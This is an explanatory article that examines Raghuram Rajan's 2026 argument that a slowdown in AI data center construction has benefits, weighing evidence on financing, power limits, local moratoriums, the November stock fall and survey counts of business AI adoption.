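# Raghuram Rajan's case that a data center slowdown is beneficial

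## What did Raghuram Rajan say about the data center slowdown?

In November 2026 the economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of the Reserve Bank of India, argued in a syndicated newspaper column that a slowdown in the artificial intelligence (AI) build-out has a good side. In his view, most businesses have barely begun to use AI for serious work, and slower building gives them time. The build-out is the heavy investment in data centers, chips and electricity for AI that the largest technology companies and many newer ones have made in the 2020s. Data centers are buildings that house computers and the power supply and cooling they need. AI companies train their models there and then run them for customers.

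A slowdown here means a fall in the rate of growth. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A country that adds ten gigawatts of data centers in one year and seven in the next has had a slowdown, but it still ends the second year with seven more gigawatts than it started with, and so with more processing power, or compute. People debating Rajan's claim can easily mistake this for a halt or a collapse, which would hurt different people and hurt them more.

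### An economist with one famous warning behind him

Rajan was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund from 2003 to 2006, ran India's central bank from 2013 to 2016 and now teaches finance at the University of Chicago. Wang (2025) summarizes his career at the start of *Former Indian Central Bank Chief on a Global Economy in Flux*, an interview for Caixin, a Chinese business news group. These posts have little to do with computers, and people listen to Rajan on AI largely because of something he said about banks.

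In August 2005, two years before the global financial crisis began, Rajan told the annual conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the financial system carried a hidden danger of massive failures. He traced the danger to the incentives facing private institutions. According to the Richmond Fed (2024), his listeners were either unmoved or derisive. Rajan remembers that the press took him for "a little bit of a crackpot".

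One correct warning is weak evidence that Rajan's next one is right, and his expertise is in banking rather than chips or language models. But the same questions still apply: who has borrowed, what income must repay the loan, and who takes the loss if the income comes late. Rajan has also commented on AI in finance in *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, which reviews a paper by the economist Markus Brunnermeier on what happens when banks and traders rely on AI systems. Such a system may pursue the wrong aim or turn down a loan application for reasons nobody can trace. It may also predict a human trader or central banker far better than the human can predict the system.

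### Who pays whom

Rajan's case about data centers depends on a chain of payments that starts with the AI lab's customers. For example, a bank that wants an AI model to answer its customers' questions pays an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the most capable models. The bank pays a subscription or a fee for each batch of text the model processes. The lab needs compute to answer the bank's questions and to train its next model, and it rents most of that compute from other companies.

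That somebody may be a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which builds data centers for itself and for customers. It may also be a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that borrows heavily to build AI computing power and rents it out. Either one pays landlords, electricity suppliers and lenders, but spends the most on equipment. Nvidia designs the chips and takes the largest share of that money, Cisco sells the gear that connects them, and TSMC and Samsung manufacture chips. Some companies have more than one of these roles. Google owns data centers, trains its Gemini models there, and sells both the models and spare compute to outsiders, including competing labs.

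Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. About two-thirds of that, roughly $27 billion, is for computing equipment, and the rest is for land, buildings and power supply. Whoever builds the campus has to raise this money before it serves its first customer, and long before they earn the money back.

For years the hyperscalers paid for their spending out of their own profits. Van Nieuwerburgh adds up the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. The total rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time would be more than the cash the five companies generate from their operations. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the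 research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the change slightly earlier, in late 2025, when the major AI companies began to spend more than their operating cash flow and raised over $100 billion of new debt. Both dates can be right if spending first exceeded cash flow in the last months of 2025 but did not do so over a full year until 2026.

Besides issuing bonds, technology companies sign leases on data centers that others will build. These leases commit them to hundreds of billions of dollars in future rent that will not appear on their balance sheets for years. Developers set up a separate company for each project, which borrows against the expected rent. Infrastructure funds, property trusts and private equity firms provide the equity, and banks and private credit funds lend the rest.

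If the bank decides that its chatbot is not worth the money, the lab earns less and may rent less compute. If enough customers decide the same, a data center owner with loans to repay starts to look for new tenants. Whether those loans are good therefore depends on how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI, which is why a finance professor would be interested in the pace of adoption.

### The column of November 2026

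In his column *The silver lining of a data-center slowdown*, Rajan (2026) welcomes "any development" that lets companies and governments bring in AI at a calmer pace and with more thought. Luxembourg's Tageblatt published the column in German on 23 November as *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (2026), or roughly "The case for a breathing space in data center construction". The month had already gone badly for AI investors. Rastogi (2026) records in *Dead Load* that the main index of US chip stocks lost 12.25% on 5 November alone.

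Rajan approaches the subject through a friend, a tenured mathematics professor who has taken a year off to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 377 open mathematical problems, the models keep improving, and the friend wonders whether the profession has a future. Rajan asks why the rest of us are so calm if AI can displace a brilliant mathematician so easily.

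Rajan complains that AI can solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, yet his bank still has no reliable chatbot that can fix a problem with a money transfer before he loses his temper and demands a human being. Navier–Stokes is a strong example because the equations describe how fluids flow, weather forecasting relies on them, and nobody could settle a basic question about their solutions for close to a century. According to Klainerman (2026), in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased internal model had solved the problem. Klainerman, who is a mathematician like Rajan's friend, seems less worried about the profession's future than the friend is.

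A chatbot that can solve mathematical problems may be no use for tracing a missing bank transfer because the two tasks have different requirements. A mathematical problem comes with all the information needed to solve it, and an expert or a proof-checking program can check the answer. To trace a transfer, a chatbot has to read the bank's payment records, verify the customer's identity, apply the bank's refund rules and have permission to move money. If it makes a mistake, the bank or the customer loses money. Little of this depends on how capable the model is. Most of it requires the bank to change its own operations, which an even better model from an even larger data center would not do for it.

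The bank story is weak evidence because it concerns one customer and one bank, and it compares the best unreleased model in the world with a product that may run on something several generations older. Rajan also reports in Tageblatt that front-runners in some industries already have bots that negotiate contracts, and others that match invoices with deliveries. To match invoices, a clerk compares what the firm ordered, what arrived and what the supplier billed, and withholds payment if they disagree. A bot can do the same for every invoice overnight. This is advanced AI use, in which a firm hands a whole task or process to a capable model, as opposed to an employee occasionally asking a chatbot a question.

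Rajan writes that mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly and that the AI abilities they can use are still modest. Surveys of companies can test the first claim, but the second is ambiguous. He probably means that companies, as now organized, can get only modest results from models that are capable of much more. Six months earlier, he had written that AI could referee his own academic papers about as well as human referees do, and anyone could buy the models that did so. He could also mean that the models on sale are weak and that the labs keep the good ones to themselves, since he does say that the labs' most wondrous research abilities are in unreleased models.

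Rajan then asks why so many AI companies devote so much compute to more sophisticated models if few customers can exploit the existing ones. He gives two reasons. One is the attraction of creating a new and faster form of intelligence. The other is a common belief that labs are in a race, and that the first to build a fully self-improving model will profit from abilities that grow exponentially. This belief rests on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI again. If each round makes the next one quicker, a lab that starts a few months ahead may see its lead widen. A lab that believes this will buy all the compute it can get, whether or not customers have asked for better models. Rajan writes that the labs already use techniques of this kind on their unreleased models.

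If Rajan is right about what drives the spending, much of the build-out serves the race, and ordinary companies get new models long before they can use them. A year of slower building would do them little harm, because they could not yet have made use of the delayed models. Meanwhile, they can keep putting their records in order and learning to use the models they have. This is the most natural way to connect the bank's bad chatbot to the silver lining, but it depends on the labs absorbing most of the shortage themselves rather than passing it on to customers through higher prices.

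Rajan's welcome for "any development" is broad. It covers a county refusing planning permission, a shortage of electrical equipment, a new safety law and a panic among lenders, each of which would slow construction and so buy time. But a panic among lenders would also bankrupt people, including some who never had anything to do with AI. Rajan, who gave the Jackson Hole speech, knows this better than most. His views on the debts are in what he wrote in the spring.

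A week before the German version of Rajan's column appeared, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) also saw a benefit in a slowdown, arguing in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that slower growth would let AI developers turn their efforts to useful applications. They focus on the benefits to sellers of AI, while Rajan is concerned mainly with the buyers and everyone affected by what they do. The two arguments partly support each other, since a lab that works on useful applications is making the sort of product that a slow-moving bank could adopt.

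### The column of May 2026

In *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Rajan (2026) was mainly worried about something different, the market euphoria, given how much the sector had borrowed. He opened with the referee reports and granted that AI would transform work. He also went along the supply chain, asking where things could go wrong.

The equipment could become obsolete too quickly. If chips and memory become faster and use less energy, the machines already in data centers lose value, and their owners have less time to earn back the cost. The $27 billion of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus costs $4.5 billion a year when spread over six years, before electricity and interest. If better chips make it uncompetitive after three years, the owner has to recover $9 billion a year from customers who can rent the newer chips elsewhere. A company that paid for its machines out of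 profits would have a few bad years, but one that borrowed might not survive.

Language models have become highly capable essentially by predicting the next word. Rajan also thought that this progress might level off until somebody found a new technique. A plateau would weaken the case for enormous training runs and the data centers that house them.

Rajan also could not see where the labs' profits would come from. The labs were investing on the assumption that the first self-improving model would dominate AI. Rajan called this implausible, though people who take the race seriously disagree. He argued that even if a model could reach the point of improving itself, competitors could catch up, for instance by hiring away the employees who knew how the leader had done it. No model had so far kept an advantage for long. Competition would erode the returns on training unless Google's Gemini, Anthropic's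 Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT came to appeal to different kinds of user, or their makers merged or colluded.

Rajan also expected state and local governments to come under political pressure to limit data centers, which use a great deal of power and raise its price for everyone. Several counties in Indiana had just declared moratoriums. He expected demands for regulation and legal liability to grow as hackers and makers of deepfakes took up AI and as children used it unsupervised, and to grow further after any disaster, such as a deadly cyberattack. He even hoped that fear of rogue AI might lead the major powers to agree to something like a Geneva Convention. Large job losses would be the strongest trigger for political pressure. He argued that companies know this and may hesitate to dismiss workers outside a recession, even where AI has made them redundant, which reduces the savings they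 bought the AI to achieve.

Rajan described AI's customers more specifically in May than in the opening of his November column. He said most large businesses were experimenting intensely with AI but had yet to use it for any process from end to end. Many still had to organize their historical data and restructure old operations so that AI could work in them and improve with experience. He thought they were right to worry about data security and about errors that could ruin a brand. He expected younger, less cautious companies to find uses sooner, and competition from them to force older companies to follow.

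He also raised a point that complicates the case for slower building. Projections already suggested that the United States would run short of compute in the following year, and a company has good reason not to reorganize itself around AI if it cannot count on access at a sensible price. Delay helps a manager who uses the time to think a project through, but one who postpones because compute is unavailable or has doubled in price may simply lose a year.

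Rajan also described an opposing effect of interrupted construction. Hyperscalers and labs would hold compute that was hard to expand, and profits might shift to them from hardware makers. They might then use less compute to train better models, which gave them only brief advantages, and sell more to companies that wanted to use existing models. Customers could then find compute easier to get during a slowdown than before it. Which effect is larger depends on how much compute goes into training, how readily the labs would give it up, and how much demand is unmet. Rajan did not estimate any of these, though they matter a great deal to whether companies would gain useful time from a slowdown or only wait for compute.

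Near the end, Rajan said that a more limited and careful rollout could give firms time to find uses of AI that augment labor instead of displacing it, and could give workers and governments time to adjust. Economists distinguish between these two ways of using the same technology. For example, a bank can give its clerks a tool that pulls up the history of a disputed transfer and drafts a reply, so that each clerk settles more cases and harder ones, or it can replace the clerks with a bot. Rajan did not explain why more time would lead firms to choose the tool over the bot. A plausible reason is that a firm in a hurry automates its existing jobs one by one, while finding a new division of labor between people and machines takes trial and error. But firms could equally well use the extra time to perfect the bot.

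Rajan said a slowdown would be bad for investors, whose hopes of quick and exceptional profits could prove unfounded. Companies with "unforgiving debt payments" would be hurt most. He thought AI would probably pay off eventually, though not every provider would survive that long.

### What changed between May and November

In May, Rajan treated an interruption in data center construction as one possibility among many. By November it was the subject of his column. The spring column listed many things that could go wrong for lenders and shareholders, and its last paragraph offered the consolation that a slower rollout gives firms and workers time. In the autumn, that benefit became the headline. Rajan may have become less concerned about the lenders, or he may have taken their troubles as known by then. Either way, the later title alone doesn't convey how bad he thought the consequences could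 be.

Rajan's view of the technology also changed. In May he saw a possible plateau, but his November column opens with OpenAI having published hundreds of manuscripts of new mathematics and the labs using AI to improve AI. This strengthens, in one respect, his argument that a slowdown gives companies and workers time to adapt. If models had stalled, companies would eventually have caught up without any slowdown in building. If models keep improving rapidly, the gap between what AI can do and what a bank does with it grows, and so does the number of workers whose jobs could change faster than they can adapt.

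Rajan sounds gloomier about companies in November than in May, and the two columns do not quite match. In May he wrote that corporate use of AI in software development and customer support was "exploding", though most large firms had no end-to-end uses. In November his example of failure is customer support at a bank. Both can be true, since a company may roll out a chatbot to millions of customers that frustrates most of them. The number of companies using AI in customer service is therefore weak evidence of whether the AI does the job, which is what Rajan's argument is about.

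Rajan wanted a slower pace before the slowdown began. In the interview with Wang in December 2025, he said of applying AI in companies' operations that "we haven't even begun to touch that", and expected the work to need more software engineers and data scientists. He thought it would take three or four years to know whether AI had raised American productivity. In March 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Former RBI Governor Raghuram Rajan Says AI Job Apocalypse May Be Exaggerated* (2026), he pointed to the automated telephone exchange as a technology that spread more slowly than people had predicted. The comparison is apt because the automatic exchange dates from the 1890s and human operators went on connecting calls for decades.

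In an earlier 2026 column, Rajan asked how the AI companies would service their massive debts and whether a financial crisis would follow. The best he could hope for was a "Goldilocks scenario", with a rollout slow enough for workers to learn to use AI in their jobs and an industry competitive enough for society at large to share the benefits. He therefore already favored a slower rollout when he wrote about the slowdown's silver lining in November. Someone with that preference will see a benefit in almost any slowdown, so the case for this one has to be judged on its own evidence.

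### The argument, premise by premise

Rajan's title claims only that the slowdown has a silver lining, meaning that it does some good, which could be true even if the slowdown were a disaster on the whole. Welcoming whatever buys time implies a stronger claim, that the good outweighs the harm. People disagree about this stronger claim, which needs four premises. The wording below is a reconstruction from both columns, since Rajan does not number his steps.

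1. Building has slowed. Data center capacity, or investment in it, is growing less quickly than it was. Announcements are a poor guide to this in either direction. Rajan told Wang, about factories and not data centers, that some companies make a habit of announcing investments and that nothing then happens. If building has not in fact slowed, the remaining premises describe a benefit that nobody has yet received.

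2. Few firms use advanced AI in daily work. Many may use AI in some form, but the ones that hand it whole tasks, like the firms with the contract and invoice bots, are a minority. The premise matters because it limits the damage. A company that already runs its operations on AI, and wants to run more of them that way, loses directly when compute is scarce.

3. Slower building gives the other firms time, and the time has value to them. Economists speak of the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an investment it cannot undo until it knows more. But any firm could wait before the slowdown too, if it was willing to watch its rivals go first. The slowdown has to add something, either by holding the rivals back as well or by letting managers plan around models that change less often. For workers and governments the case is simpler, because they never had the choice of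 waiting in the first place.

4. The gain outweighs the harm. On one side are better-planned uses of AI, fewer abrupt job losses and more time for rules. On the other are the lenders and builders whose income depended on growth, the customers who pay more for scarce compute, and the benefits of AI that everyone gets later. This premise depends on the cause of the slowdown more than the other three do. A county moratorium and a credit crisis may take the same number of gigawatts off the total and leave very different bills.

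## Has data center growth slowed, and why?

Rajan's case assumes that data center growth has slowed, but whether it has depends on which stage you measure. A developer announces a data center, raises the money, builds it, then connects it to the grid and switches on the computers. Years can pass between the announcement and the first paying customer, and many projects never get that far. In the autumn of 2026, the news about loans and permits was mostly bad, while Nvidia was selling twice as much as a year before, so accurate figures could support opposite conclusions.

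### Capacity announced

Working from the industry's plans, Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts after that. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, warns against reading such scenarios as predictions. On 29 October, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) predicted in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that developers would have to postpone or cancel many of the announced projects, because lenders were becoming reluctant and the public hated data centers.

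The investment research firm Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35% of the planned American data center pipeline was credible, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). That would leave about 105 of Van Nieuwerburgh's 301 gigawatts, though Bernstein and Van Nieuwerburgh may not have counted the same projects.

Developers often request power at several sites when they intend to build at one, so some of the gigawatts in the pipeline were never going to be built, and removing them from the list doesn't reduce construction. Problems at actual projects are better evidence of a slowdown. Parekh cites a count by RegLayer, a regulatory data firm, of at least 47 large data center projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, in 2026. RegLayer calls the count conservative. But it combines delayed and stopped projects, and a project that opens six months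 late is a much smaller loss than one that never opens. Without a matching count for 2025, it is also unclear whether 47 is a lot.

The hyperscalers' budgets are more reliable than lists of sites, because these companies report their spending every quarter. Rastogi finds that the four biggest spenders repeatedly raised their plans during 2026, to more than $700 billion for the year. Individual sites have still lost their backers. Parekh cites a newspaper report that Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of a planned data center in Loughton, England, though the developer, Nscale, says that its relationship with Microsoft has not changed.

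Analysts expected six companies, the five in Van Nieuwerburgh's total plus SpaceX, to spend a combined $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion in 2027. This consensus comes from a Morgan Stanley report that 高 summarizes in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The original five are on course to double their spending in 2026, an increase of about $400 billion. The consensus implies a further rise of only $200 billion to $300 billion in 2027, or roughly 25% to 40%, even with the extra company included. Spending would reach a record, but its growth would slow. Morgan Stanley's own forecast of $1.4 trillion would mean no slowdown in dollars. Both forecasts predate the companies' October results and the November collapse in share prices.

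### Capacity financed

Borrowing has fallen more sharply than anything else. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 and about $23 billion in September, a drop of four-fifths. In September, AI borrowers sold no bonds in the American investment-grade market, where companies with sound credit ratings borrow. These figures come from the same Morgan Stanley report, and writers in several languages have repeated them, often in gloomier terms than the bank's. For instance, 吳 (2026) reported them to Taiwanese readers in *AI債務市場急凍* ("AI debt market suddenly freezes").

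Morgan Stanley called the September 2026 drop in AI borrowing a pause and gave three reasons: companies had done much of the year's borrowing in the first half, new data centers were meeting regulatory and political resistance, and a steep rise in interest rates was forcing some projects to renegotiate their terms. The bank earns fees from selling bonds, so it has a motive to be optimistic. But June was the busiest month of the year, so comparing September with June makes the drop look dramatic. AI borrowers issued $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $52 billion a month, up from $216 billion in all of 2025, or $18 billion a month. September's total was well below the 2026 monthly average but slightly above the 2025 one.

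What happened after September is less clear. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that by late October AI borrowers had helped push corporate bond sales past a record from the pandemic. But a total for the year can break a record even when its latest months are weak. At the end of November, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a new market estimate for the year so far. This estimate may come from a different series than Morgan Stanley's $466 billion, with different rules about what to include, so subtracting one from the other may not show how much AI companies borrowed in October and November. If the two figures are comparable, the companies borrowed $133 billion in those months, which would be a healthy recovery.

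Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, reports that the Federal Reserve found more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing issued in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Nvidia, had also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. Developers borrow against such leases, so the total is a fair sign of future construction. The industry raised far more money over the year as a whole than in 2025, although the pace dropped in September. Morgan Stanley expected the fourth quarter to be busier than September but not as busy as the first half.

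### Capacity under construction and in operation

Construction is harder to follow than borrowing, because work on a site can slow without an announcement. Some of the newer companies have built very little of what they have sold. SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls, has contracts worth $430 billion in future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but has not completed any data centers. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August and plans for nearly 500,000. Parekh takes both cases as signs of strain. They may be, but young companies in a boom usually plan to build much more than they have finished.

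Nvidia's sales are the best available indicator of what companies are installing, because data center owners buy the chips near the end of construction. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. About 93% of it, or $108 billion, came from data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the computing equipment for a one-gigawatt campus costs $27 billion. At that price, $108 billion would equip four campuses if Nvidia supplied everything, and more than four in practice, since other companies supply part of the equipment. However, some of the chips replace older ones, and revenue also rises when prices do.

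These results don't prove that the slowdown is imaginary. Nvidia's quarter ended in late October, before the elections and the worst of the market fall, and many customers had placed their orders long before that. A company that lost its financing in September would have kept receiving chips it had already paid for. Some buyers may also take delivery before they have the electricity to run the chips. Nvidia's sales do show that no slowdown had reached the equipment stage by October. The evidence on gigawatts under construction is thinner and doesn't establish that the total has fallen.

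Capacity in operation is the slowest of the four measures to respond, since it keeps rising as long as companies open more data centers than they close. Electricity use is a reasonable proxy for it. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026) reports that data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*).

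To double in five years, consumption has to grow by about 16% a year. That rate supports the view that the build-out is healthy, and it rules out a halt. But the projection is far more modest than developers' plans. Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 gigawatts would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours in a year at full capacity, or about 1,100 at 70%. The IEA expects global consumption to rise by only 515 terawatt-hours by 2030. The two-year difference in end dates explains part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably data centers that the IEA expects to be delayed or never built.

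### Dearer credit and doubts about revenue

Higher interest rates make every loan more expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which sets a floor for corporate borrowing rates, had risen above 5% by the time of Morgan Stanley's report. Higher rates immediately raise costs for a data center owner who borrows most of the money for a campus. The report describes Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as largely insensitive to higher rates, since they hold more cash than debt and expect high returns on their investments.

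That confidence needs some qualification because, as Rastogi notes, three of those four companies spent more on capital projects in the September quarter than their operations brought in. Amazon generated $42 billion of cash and spent $77 billion. Only Microsoft still paid for all its building out of operating cash. The others can borrow easily, but they now depend on people willing to lend to them or buy their shares.

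For weaker borrowers, doubt about whether they will repay matters more than the level of interest rates. One of CoreWeave's bonds fell so far in October that its yield rose above 15%, ten percentage points more than the American government was paying. The general level of interest rates cannot explain a gap of that size. CoreWeave has signed leases of 15 years or more on its data centers and rents the capacity to customers such as Meta and OpenAI for shorter periods. If customers do not renew, or renew only at a lower price, CoreWeave still owes the rent. According to Parekh, bond prices at one point implied a better than 60% chance that it would miss its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational, and the company's shares later recovered some of their loss.

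Oracle is a much larger and older company, and its lenders have had trouble too. It needed a loan of about $18 billion for Project Jupiter, a data center development in New Mexico. Santander, Jefferies and other banks struggled to sell the loan on to investors, and in September dealers quoted it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. A bank that can sell a loan only at a loss will be careful about making the next one. 吳 attributes the difficulty to construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and uncertainty about the project's electricity. The rating agency S&P had already cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade in July.

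Many of these cases reflect a fear that AI will not earn enough. The research firm Gartner estimated in mid-October that the industry would spend about twice as much on infrastructure through 2030 as it would take in related revenue. Investors had become more nervous well before then. In its autumn survey of 23 people at banks, brokers and funds, the Federal Reserve found that 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. That is a large increase, though the sample is small. Morgan Stanley denied that worsening fundamentals contributed to September's lull, which is plausible for Amazon and Microsoft but hard to believe for CoreWeave.

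### Power, equipment and the neighbors

A developer with enough money may still be unable to get electricity. According to the IEA, delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory, and chip-packaging factories hold back growth. Planned projects in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Some American utility regulators now refuse to connect a data center unless it brings its own power supply. At Loughton, where Microsoft reportedly pulled out, the grid operator does not expect to deliver the electricity until the 2030s.

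These limits are probably the strongest reason companies will build less than they have announced. They are a poor explanation for the drop in borrowing between June and September, because grids and transformer factories change slowly and were no worse in September than in June. But they do make the financial problems worse. Anthropic can back out of a $45 billion contract with Nscale if a big project in West Virginia runs late. Lenders will therefore charge Nscale more if it is unclear when the power will arrive.

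Local opposition works in much the same way, and it grew quickly during 2026. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Bernstein and Bloom write in *The Data Center Pause We Need* (2026) that local moratoriums have spread to Virginia, Georgia and even Texas, and that more than two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers in their communities. Residents worry about the environment and the price of electricity. Bernstein and Bloom favor a pause to reach agreements between builders, unions and host communities. Construction unions mostly oppose one because their members would lose the work.

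More than 1,000 American communities tried to impose moratoriums or other restrictions in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count that Parekh cites. These restrictions do not necessarily reduce the total number of data centers. In *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, Schrager argues that states have little real control over the technology, because another state will build what the first refuses. This was a good argument when only a few Indiana counties were refusing, but it gets weaker with every state that joins them. Developers need places with both spare electricity and willing neighbors, and those places are filling up. Even a moratorium that only displaces a project will usually delay it, because moving takes time.

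New York's moratorium covers new data centers and does not affect those already running. Moratoriums like this reduce announced capacity first and operating capacity only years later, so they cannot have had much effect yet on how much compute a bank or an AI lab can rent.

### The elections and the market fall

Democrats swept the US midterm elections on Tuesday 3 November, and voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Technology shares rose the next day but crashed on Thursday. The main index of American chip stocks fell 12.25% (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026), and the wider Nasdaq Composite fell 5.52%. Nvidia's shares fell 9.18%, or about $447 billion, according to 郑's *“史上最惨烈交易日之一”！美股科技股遭血洗，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026). Estimates of the total loss across the market are around $3 trillion.

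President Trump blamed the Democrats' victories for the fall in tech stocks, and many investors seem to have agreed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026) relays an AFP report that investors were weighing whether the newly elected officials would curb construction. They had reason to, since MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny.

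MacCarthy and Klaus nevertheless call the election story a rewriting of history. They argue that investors had already recognized that AI's revenue would not match the spending, and that AI shares had fallen sharply for that reason weeks before the election. The dates support them. CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week of October. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October, a loss of $500 billion, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Cracks start to widen in AI boom* (2026). The next day, Rapley's *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* (2026) described investors who still believed in the technology but wanted something concrete before investing more.

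Rastogi writes that the crash left chip stocks more than a third below their June peak. If they lost 12.25% on 5 November, they were already about a quarter below the peak that morning, so most of the decline came before the crash. Fear of the elections may explain some of that earlier decline, since polls had long shown how unpopular data centers were, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The election explains the date of the panic better than doubts about revenue do. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* that nobody announced any bad news that day. Doubts about revenue had been around for weeks, so they do not explain why investors panicked on that Thursday. The election does not explain the date perfectly either, because the results were largely known on Wednesday, when shares went up. Perhaps investors needed a day to work out what the local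 votes meant for chip orders.

Comparing which companies lost most may help distinguish between the two explanations. Restrictions on building should hurt companies that sell chips but could help those that already own data centers, because compute would become scarcer and rents would rise. Weak revenue should hurt both. Chip stocks fell more than twice as far as the Nasdaq, and CoreWeave's shares rebounded within a week. This is only slight evidence for the election explanation, because chip companies would also suffer most if their customers ran out of money, and CoreWeave had just reported its earnings.

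The most likely explanation is that doubts about revenue caused most of the autumn's losses and the elections triggered the worst day. World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026) similarly calls fear of Democratic restrictions the catalyst for the fall, not its fundamental cause. The outlet sympathizes with neither the Democrats nor the industry, so it had little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

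Later events also suggest that the elections were not the only cause. Nvidia reported its doubled revenue on 17 November, but AI shares fell hard again that same week (NPR, *The AI boom had a really bad week*, 2026). Investors were evidently worried about sales in later years. In late November, chip stocks soared on the reinstatement of a chief executive, then lost most of the gain a day later (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, 2026). They fell more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen that much two months in a row (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). In the first week of December, the SOX index climbed back above 10,000, then fell 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026).

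An index that moves like this is a bad guide to construction, because builders don't stop work when share prices fall for a day. Share prices matter to the build-out mainly because the hyperscalers have begun to sell shares to pay for it. Rastogi reports that Meta is selling up to $97.5 billion of new shares and that Alphabet raised about $62 billion that way in the first nine months of the year. If Meta's share price falls by a fifth, Meta has to issue a quarter more shares to raise the same sum, and its existing shareholders may start to ask whether it needs so many data centers. Furman (2026) argues in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that the stock market boom has done more for growth than the construction has. If he is right, the crash may also matter more to the American economy than the construction does.

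### Which slowdown?

The evidence indicates that new commitments have slowed, mainly among companies that have to borrow to build. Neoclouds and developers pay more to borrow, wait longer for power, and have fewer places to build. The elections came too late to have caused any of these problems, though they will probably make them worse once the winners take office. The hyperscalers were still raising their budgets in the autumn, and the only sign of a slowdown among them is that analysts expected those budgets to grow more slowly in 2027. Equipment sales had not slowed by October, and the amount of compute in operation is still rising.

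Rajan's premise is partly true but somewhat premature. A data center whose owner raised the money in the spring of 2026 will probably open in 2027 or 2028, regardless of September's bond sales. Companies that rent compute may not notice a slowdown until after that, and new capacity will keep arriving in the meantime. The breathing space that Rajan welcomes is mostly still to come, and its length will depend on whether lenders regain confidence.

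## How many companies use advanced AI in daily work?

Extra time is most useful to companies that have yet to work out what to do with AI. Rajan thinks most companies are in that position, but the published figures seem to leave room for argument. Estimates of the share of American businesses that use AI range from a quarter to more than half, and estimates of the share of American employees who use it at work range from one in six to about half. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom the researchers counted and what they accepted as use. The lack of any survey that directly measures advanced AI use is a harder problem.

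### Counting firms

The official American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau questions a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reproduces part of the AI question, which asks about use in the last two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of establishments use AI, the latest result, citing a tracker that Goldman Sachs published on 1 December. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms and lowest among farms, hauliers and builders.

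Use is growing steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of companies using AI between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. These figures can't be reliably compared with those from earlier years because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. A furniture factory that used AI only to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

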